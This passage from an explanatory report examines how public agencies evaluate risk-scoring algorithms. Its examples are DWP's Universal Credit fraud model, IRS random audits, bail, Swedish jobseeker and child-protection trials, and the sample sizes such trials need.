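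"Fraudulent" here means that an employee declined the request. If she declines a request from someone entitled to an advance, DWP counts the model's flag as correct. Claimants can appeal or apply again, but the assessment doesn't say whether a successful appeal changes the label.

### Differences between groups

The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. In the following table, a value of 2 means that something was twice as likely as in the comparison group:

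| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that an employee declined a flagged request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
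| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The high figure of 49.24 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1 percent of the data and can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is stronger evidence of a problem. The model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, although employees were much less likely to decline their requests once flagged. DWP acknowledged that the model wasn't working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

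DWP considers it a good sign when both numbers in a row are above 1 or both are below 1, because the model then flags a group more often when its flags for that group are more often right. Couples pass this test, since both of their numbers are below 1. But suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 requests from single claimants, and employees decline 30 of those and approve 70. The published ratios then imply that it flags 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and that employees decline 6 of those and approve 77. Couples would still be more likely than single people to face a check that finds nothing.

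Under the same assumptions, non-UK nationals would face 161 checks that find nothing for every 70 among UK nationals. Flags are right about as often for both groups, but non-UK nationals get many more of them. This could be because fraudulent requests are more common among people recorded as non-UK nationals, some of whom may have given false details. It could also be because employees are quicker to decline their requests.

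The random control sample could help here by showing how often employees decline requests from each group when the requests are picked at random. But the fairness assessment's figures on declined requests cover only those the model flagged, and the control sample may be too small to compare groups. Random selection also wouldn't show whether employees judge non-UK nationals more harshly. To test that, DWP would need people who can't see the claimant's nationality to review the same requests again.

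Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could analyse. Claimants can answer questions about ethnicity and other characteristics, but the response rate among those the model flagged was below DWP's minimum of 70 percent.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, looked into the nationality gap and closed the matter in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown it confidential evidence that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but other features can still carry information about nationality.

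### Savings and objections

Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had saved less than 5 million pounds in three years. Employees declined about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, so each refusal saved at most about 700 pounds on average. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, totalling 800 million pounds, in 2024–25 alone.

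Schofield argues that better controls overall have prevented far more fraud. The National Audit Office earlier estimated suspected fraud at £100–150 million over 18 months. DWP's own estimates fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. These two ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen between those years. Even if it did, DWP can't attribute the fall to the model without a comparison.

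Schofield also acknowledges that DWP has no formal program of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. This is surprising, because the model's control sample could in principle provide an estimate. Perhaps the sample is too small, or the quick review before payment misses too much fraud.

Campaigners question whether such small savings justify the model. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, doubts that the model is proportionate. DWP didn't tell Trendall whether the savings exceed what it has spent on the model. Amnesty International objects that DWP may have built a system that nobody can test for discrimination, because the data on race and other characteristics are missing.

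Secrecy is another common complaint. DWP withheld 17 fields of the transparency record because it said the details could help fraudsters. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls on the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. DWP replies that employees make every decision and that the model causes little delay. The median wait for flagged requests that employees approved was one day longer than for requests that no fraud control had picked out. But half of these claimants may have waited at least that long, and people usually ask for an advance because they need money quickly.

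The concern about secrecy seems justified, because DWP could publish the size of the control sample and the two fraud rates behind its ratio without explaining how the model recognises fraud. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between groups. The minister gave none of these figures and answered that DWP doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That may be true if DWP doesn't count the review of an advance as an investigation.

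The published figures may also be out of date. In July 2026, DWP wrote to MPs about a newer effectiveness assessment (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

### A separate DWP tool

Another DWP benefit tool also mixes cases, according to campaigners. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating it in 2021 because they suspected that it unfairly targeted disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* doesn't name the tool. It reports that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score, and that caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high- and low-risk cases without ever seeing the scores.

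Foxglove concluded that the algorithm doesn't influence the outcome of a caseworker's review, and ended its case. The conclusion is reasonable for what happens once a caseworker opens a file. But if high-scoring claimants make up a larger share of the mix sent for review than of the whole caseload, the score still affects who gets reviewed. Foxglove doesn't give the proportions, and its account relies largely on what DWP disclosed.

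### Random tax audits and targeted exploration

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits some tax returns at random to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It also uses the results to improve how it selects other returns for audit.

Random audits can help researchers study racial disparities in audit rates. If the IRS audits one racial group more often than another, its targeted audits alone can't show whether that group underpays more tax or whether the selection method is at fault. Random audits show how much underpayment auditors can detect in each group. Researchers still have to estimate taxpayers' race, because tax returns don't ask for it.

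An agency can choose a method between pure targeting and a simple lottery. Researchers call this type of problem a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because a gambler learns how well a machine pays only by playing it. Exploitation means playing the machine that has paid best so far, and exploration means trying the others to learn how well they pay.

Marta's city could combine the two by dividing its 10,000 claims into bands by risk score and drawing files by lot within each band. The city doesn't know the true number of errors in the third column, but the table includes it to show how the method works:

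| Score band | Claims | Files with an error | Checks | Errors found | Errors that each finding represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1,000 | 300 | 900 | 270 | 1.11 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 400 | 50 | 5 | 80 |
| Low | 5,000 | 300 | 50 | 3 | 100 |

The 1,000 checks find 278 errors, almost as many as the 280 in the earlier example. But all 100 exploratory checks now go to files that the city wouldn't otherwise have opened. Multiplying the errors found in each band by the last column gives a correct estimate of 300 + 400 + 300 = 1,000 errors in the whole caseload.

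However, the estimate would rise by 100 if investigators happened to find one more error in the low band. The city can make it more reliable by moving checks from the high band to the others, but it will then find fewer errors. Some exploration methods instead select the files with the least certain predictions. This may improve the model faster, but if other files have no chance of being checked, the city can no longer estimate errors in the whole caseload without further assumptions.

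*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) develops a method that lets the IRS choose explicitly between recovering more tax and estimating underpayment more precisely. The estimate stays unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The results suggest that the IRS could recover more money by shifting audits towards returns with larger understatements, which tend to come from people with higher incomes. It is still unclear from the research how taxpayers would respond to this change, and some might evade more tax if they expected fewer audits.

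### Is it fair to investigate people without suspicion?

A random check can mean bank statements, interviews and worry for someone who has given the agency no reason to doubt her. DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, which check Universal Credit claims that DWP thinks may be incorrect, show how heavy this burden can be. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman describes how repeated reviews harmed her, even though DWP knew about her history of suicidal thoughts. One person's account can't show how common such harm is, but a random check that made the same demands could also cause it.

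Targeted checks also fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. In 2024–25, DWP found that 20 percent of the claims it reviewed were incorrect, below the 24 percent it had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The other four in five claims were correct. By November 2026, DWP was testing a machine learning model to help choose claims for these reviews, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports. If that trial includes a random control sample, DWP will be able to tell whether the model finds incorrect claims more often than random selection would.

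Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as suspicion. A tip that someone has hidden a job is about that person, whereas a high score only means that the person resembles people whose files contained errors. If resemblance is a weak reason to investigate someone, the ethical difference between a random check and a model's flag is smaller than it seems. In the city's example, moving 100 checks to the lottery raises the number of people with correct files who are checked from 700 to 720, but the city may also discover that its model has been flagging one group unfairly for years.

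A lottery gives everyone in it the same chance of being checked, but the check itself is harder on some people than on others. Having to produce three months of bank statements may overwhelm some claimants, even if others find it only a nuisance. The lottery also covers only people who depend on the agency, so a country that randomly checks benefit claimants but not taxpayers still treats poorer people with more suspicion.

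The agency can reduce the harm by starting with records it already holds, continuing to pay people during the check and not selecting the same person again for several years. It could tell people afterwards that they were picked at random, since telling them at the start might let the investigator find out. Exempting people who are seriously ill would spare them the stress, but the agency would then have no random checks to show whether its model treats them fairly. Reviewing their existing records without contacting them may be the best compromise, though it will miss some errors.

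## How can an agency tell whether officials, the algorithm or both together decide better?

Before an agency compares officials with an algorithm, it has to choose a measure of what counts as a correct decision. Past decisions are the easiest measure to get, but using them rewards a model for copying officials' mistakes. Suppose caseworkers in Marta's city decided 10 percent of past claims wrongly. A model that copies all of their decisions is 100 percent accurate against this record, while a model that gets every claim right is only 90 percent accurate. Agreement rates have the same weakness, because they also rise when a model copies officials' mistakes.

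### Choosing a yardstick

The main alternatives are later outcomes, appeal results and a second decision by experts.

Later outcomes, such as whether a family lost its home, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the file. But the agency often sees them only for cases it decided one way, and its decision can change the outcome. Records of outcomes can also be poor. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studies an algorithm that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to recommend support for jobseekers. When the service checked its files by hand, 20 to 25 percent contained notes about a new job or full-time studies that were missing from the data used to train the algorithm.

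The outcome also has to match the agency's aim. The Swedish service wants to help the people most at risk of long unemployment, but it also wants to raise total employment. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20 percent chance of finding work alone and 25 percent with a training program, and another has 50 percent alone and 70 percent with the program. The first is at greater risk, but the second gains more. Rambjer combines the two aims in a formula for the value of giving someone a place:

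α × (risk of unemployment without the program) + (1 − α) × (gain from the program)

Here α is the weight on risk. The values for the two jobseekers are equal when α is one third, so the first should get the place if α is higher and the second if it is lower. Even perfect predictions of risk wouldn't show which weight is right.

Appeal results miss most wrong approvals and, as in Michigan, wrong decisions that nobody contests. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 people, 40 of whom appeal and win. An algorithm wrongly refuses 150, but its letters are harder to understand, so only 30 appeal and win. The algorithm looks better if the agency counts successful appeals, even though it wrongly refused 50 more people. An appeal can also succeed on new evidence, in which case the original decision may have been right given what was known at the time.

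Experts can decide a random sample of cases again, without knowing who or what decided them first. This works for both approvals and refusals, but it is expensive, and experts who trained in the same office may share its habits. If they read only the file, they also miss whatever the caseworker learned by phone. Carefully investigating the case again is better than rereading the file, though the applicant's situation may have changed by then.

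### Comparing three ways to decide

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for comparing a human alone, a human who sees an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. A lottery determines for each case whether the human sees the recommendation. The human always makes the final decision, so an agency can use this design even where the law doesn't let an algorithm decide.

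Their example is bail, where the selective labels problem hides how people would have behaved if a judge had released them without conditions. In the following invented trial, a judge decides 1,000 cases with the recommendation and 1,000 without it:

| Result | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released, didn't reoffend | 560 | 555 |
| Released, reoffended | 140 | 125 |
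| Had to pay bail, so behaviour after unconditional release is unknown | 300 | 320 |

The recommendation reduced the number of wrong releases by 15. Nobody can count how many people had to pay bail unnecessarily, but we can calculate how that number changed. Apart from chance, the lottery gives both groups the same number of people, N, who wouldn't reoffend if released. The judge alone released 560 of them, so N − 560 had to pay bail unnecessarily. With the recommendation, the judge released 555, so N − 555 had to pay, which is 5 more. The total number of errors therefore fell by 10, although the judge's original total could be anything from 140 to 440.

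The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If an unnecessary bail requirement is ℓ times as bad as a wrong release, the change in harm is:

(change in wrong releases) − ℓ × (change in correct releases) = −15 + 5ℓ

The recommendation therefore reduces harm only if ℓ is below 3.

The comparison requires a lottery to decide in which cases the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. The recommendation must affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. It must also not influence her decisions in later cases, because a judge who learns from the recommendations may apply what she learned when she can't see them, which would make her decisions in the two groups too similar.

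The algorithm alone is harder to evaluate because it didn't decide any cases. Its recommendations are known for every case, however, so they can be set beside the decisions the judge made alone:

| Judge alone | Algorithm | Cases | Additional errors if the algorithm decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Release | 550 | 0 |
| Bail | Bail | 240 | 0 |
| Release | Bail | 150, of whom 30 reoffended | 120 − 30 = 90 |
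| Bail | Release | 60, behaviour unknown | Between −60 and 60 |

When the judge and the algorithm agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their errors. In the last row, the algorithm would make 60 more errors than the judge if all of these people would have reoffended and 60 fewer if none would have. Overall, it would make between 30 and 150 more errors, so the judge is better even on the assumption most favourable to the algorithm. If the last row had 120 cases instead of 60, the range would be from 30 fewer errors to 210 more, and the comparison would be inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues can sometimes narrow the range by combining the two groups, because the judge may release people in one group whose counterparts in the other had to pay bail.

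### The Dane County court trial

The researchers applied this method to a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judicial officer either requires cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the PSA was available in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

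Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Without seeing the PSA, the judge disagreed with its recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but didn't significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong, as measured by new crimes.

The algorithm alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The judge alone was clearly better if an unnecessary bail requirement is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. At lower ratios the result was ambiguous, and the algorithm did not come out ahead at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to the language model Llama 3, which was also harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about what a newer model could do with a full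 case file.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58 percent when it wasn't. But 28 percent of all defendants had new criminal activity with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

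Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may have been poor at distinguishing high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, and bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. This is a problem for the interim analysis, which counts bail as correct for anyone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what would happen after release without bail, and that using both possible outcomes would require stronger assumptions.

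The interim analysis could also miss a small benefit. With about 945 cases in each group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in a 25 percent rate only if the change is at least about 5.5 points. Grimon and Mills say an earlier analysis of the trial covered one judge, who may not be typical. Defence lawyers could also see the PSA when it was available. If they discussed it with their clients, it could have affected their clients' behaviour directly, which would violate one of the method's conditions.

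### Swedish caseworkers who depart from the algorithm

In the Swedish study, Rambjer examined whether officials improve on an algorithm when they override it. The algorithm predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends either an independent job search or a support program. Caseworkers always see the recommendation, so the study has no decisions made without the algorithm. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so their assignment is close to random. Rambjer could therefore compare caseworkers who often depart from the recommendation with those who rarely do, using 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

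Caseworkers overrode the recommendation in 13.5 percent of cases. On average, this lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with always following the recommendation. The estimated effect after 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant, and Rambjer had 12-month data for fewer than half of the decisions. Most of the six-month loss came from which people caseworkers sent to programs, not how many, so it can't be explained mainly by programs delaying people's job searches.

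Caseworkers were also worse at directing programs to people who needed them. Among the jobseekers they left to search alone, 56.5 percent found full-time work within six months, compared with an estimated 56.6 percent if everyone had followed the algorithm. But caseworkers were more selective, leaving 87.4 percent of jobseekers to search alone when the algorithm would have left 91 percent, so their rate should have been higher. When Rambjer held the share left to search alone equal, the caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

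Poor predictions don't fully explain this. When caseworkers overrode a recommendation for job search assistance because they thought jobseekers had a high chance of finding work, those jobseekers did 6.8 points better than Rambjer's estimated average for all jobseekers. Only 47 caseworkers gave this reason, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that some overrides served other aims. For example, the algorithm recommended programs to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted places towards people born in Sweden. Employment then fell among Swedish-born jobseekers and didn't change among immigrants.

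The study is a working paper, and Rambjer had to infer many of the decisions because the records have no field for them. If a jobseeker didn't start a program within three months, Rambjer usually counted this as a decision for an independent search. Some apparent overrides may therefore be cases where the jobseeker never took up a place.

The service also weakened the algorithm by using cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment. These gave less priority to people who had recently lost their jobs but were at high risk. Only about 5 percent of caseworkers did better than the original scores, while 20 percent did better than the version in use. An agency should therefore test the system as its officials use it, including the cut-offs, not only the model.

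### Trials in child protection

The results are more encouraging in child protection. In Grimon and Mills' randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, teams could consult a risk score for some reports of maltreatment but not for others. Children whose teams had access to the score had 29 percent fewer injury-related hospitalisations, a fall of 6 percentage points, although teams investigated about the same share of reports with or without it.

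Hospital records are a good measure here because neither the screening team nor the algorithm produces them, though they miss injuries that nobody treats. The researchers added a detailed plan for using these records to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, in September 2022, when they had just received the descriptions of the data. This makes it less likely that they chose the outcome because its results looked good, but the plan lists many kinds of hospital visit, which left them some choice.

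Officials' departures from the score seem to have helped. Among children with high scores, teams with the tool identified some who later came to little harm. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool let them concentrate on the new allegation, which the score didn't take into account. Grimon and Mills also estimated the best result the algorithm could have achieved alone. The teams with the tool compared favourably with that result on harm to children, but the estimate is imprecise.

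Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a similar trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and were more often placed in foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The drop in reports is a good sign, but it could be partly because more of these children no longer lived at home.

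In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a tool in another large US county without using a lottery. For technical reasons, screening teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. When teams could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were small and faded over time, and the score didn't lead to more investigations of high-risk reports.

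This evidence is weaker because morning and afternoon sessions differed in other ways. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although their reports had the same average risk score. The usual solution is a difference-in-differences analysis, which checks whether the gap between two groups changed after the launch. The paper describes its design as difference-in-differences, but states in its limitations section that unreliable timestamps made such an analysis impossible.

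Haim and Vaithianathan also argue that following the score would have worked better than the teams' decisions. They judge this by whether the agency removed a child from home within two years, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. This measure favours the algorithm, since the teams had to decide instead whether the current report met the legal standard for an investigation.

| Study | How it made the comparison | Did showing the algorithm's output help? | Did officials' overrides help? |
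| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, bail | Lottery | No clear effect | Yes, compared with always following the algorithm |
| Rambjer, jobseekers | Near-random assignment to caseworkers | Not tested | No, at six months; unclear at 12 |
| Grimon and Mills, child protection | Lottery | Yes, fewer injuries | Probably |
| Baron and colleagues, child protection | Randomised trial | Yes, fewer later reports | Unclear |
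| Haim and Vaithianathan, child protection | Morning and afternoon sessions | Small changes in decisions, which faded | Unclear |

One reason the results differ may be that officials had information the algorithm didn't. Child protection teams could see the new allegation. Swedish caseworkers also learned things in their meetings, but they may have used what they learned for aims other than employment.

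### How many cases does a trial need?

Suppose caseworkers in Marta's city make errors in 10 percent of claims, and the city wants to know whether showing them a score lowers this to 8 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting such an improvement if it exists, with a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. For two groups of equal size with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about:

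n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200. Smaller improvements require far more cases:

| Error rate falls from 10 percent to | Cases in each group | Time needed with 10,000 claims a year | Time needed with 1,000 claims a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 430 | About 1 month | About 10 months |
| 8 percent | 3,200 | About 8 months | More than 6 years |
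| 9 percent | 13,500 | Almost 3 years | 27 years |

These numbers hold only if the experts who check the decisions are always right. If the experts are wrong in a random 5 percent of cases, the measured error rates become 14 and 12.2 percent, and the city needs about 5,500 cases in each group instead of 3,200.

The city can run the lottery by caseworker or by claim. If it gives the score to some caseworkers and not to others, it needs more cases, because decisions by the same caseworker resemble one another and so each provides less information. With 100 claims per caseworker and a correlation of only 0.02 between decisions by the same person, the city needs about three times as many cases as it would if the decisions were independent. A lottery for each claim avoids this, but then the same caseworker decides with and without the score, and what she learns from one claim may affect how she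 decides the next.

A small agency will therefore seldom be able to run a conclusive trial alone. If it tries anyway and finds no significant difference, the tool may still have an effect. The agency could run a joint trial with others that use the same tool, provided their rules and applicants are similar enough. Otherwise it can test only for large effects.

Comparing officials alone with the algorithm alone takes less work than testing them together, because both can decide the same claims as long as the officials don't see the algorithm's output. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so experts need to check only the disagreements. Suppose officials are wrong in 10 percent of claims, the algorithm is wrong in 8 percent, and they disagree on 10 percent. The agency then needs about 2,000 claims to detect the difference in error rates, and experts have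 to check about 200 of them. An office with 1,000 claims a year could do this in two years. The agency would still need a lottery to find out how officials decide with the score on their screens.

### Why a trial at launch expires

A trial measures one version of a tool, used by particular officials on the cases of the time. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the effects faded even though teams seemed to use the tool more often. A trial that ended after the first few months would have missed this decline. The researchers suggest that staff had already learned what they could from the score or had learned to disregard it, or that the predictions had become less accurate after the pandemic.

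The Swedish service replaced its algorithm in April 2023 because it performed poorly, so Rambjer's results describe a version that is no longer in use. Override rates could be quite different with a better algorithm.

Dane County stopped its lottery when the trial ended. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The trial found no benefit, but the summary of its final results is dated January 2024, four years later. In the meantime, the county used the tool without knowing this result and no longer had a comparison group for measuring whether the effect had changed.

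To keep measuring, an agency needs a permanent sample of cases that officials decide without the algorithm's score. Suppose Marta's city sets aside a tenth of its 10,000 claims a year. To detect a difference between error rates of 10 and 8 percent, it needs about 1,900 claims decided without the score, which takes almost two years. This assumes the city's records show which decisions in both groups were wrong. If experts have to check each decision, the city can check equal numbers from the two groups, but it will need more time.

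The city also has to record which model version produced each score and when any threshold or rule changed. It should follow every group of cases for the same length of time. If the outcome is foster care placement within two years, last year's cases will look safer than older ones because there has been less time for a placement to happen.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the city tests each month's results separately at the usual 5 percent level, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing has changed. It can reduce that chance by requiring stronger evidence from each monthly test, but it will then notice real problems later. It should also decide before the first result arrives how large a rise in errors would make it withdraw the tool, and who has the authority to withdraw it.
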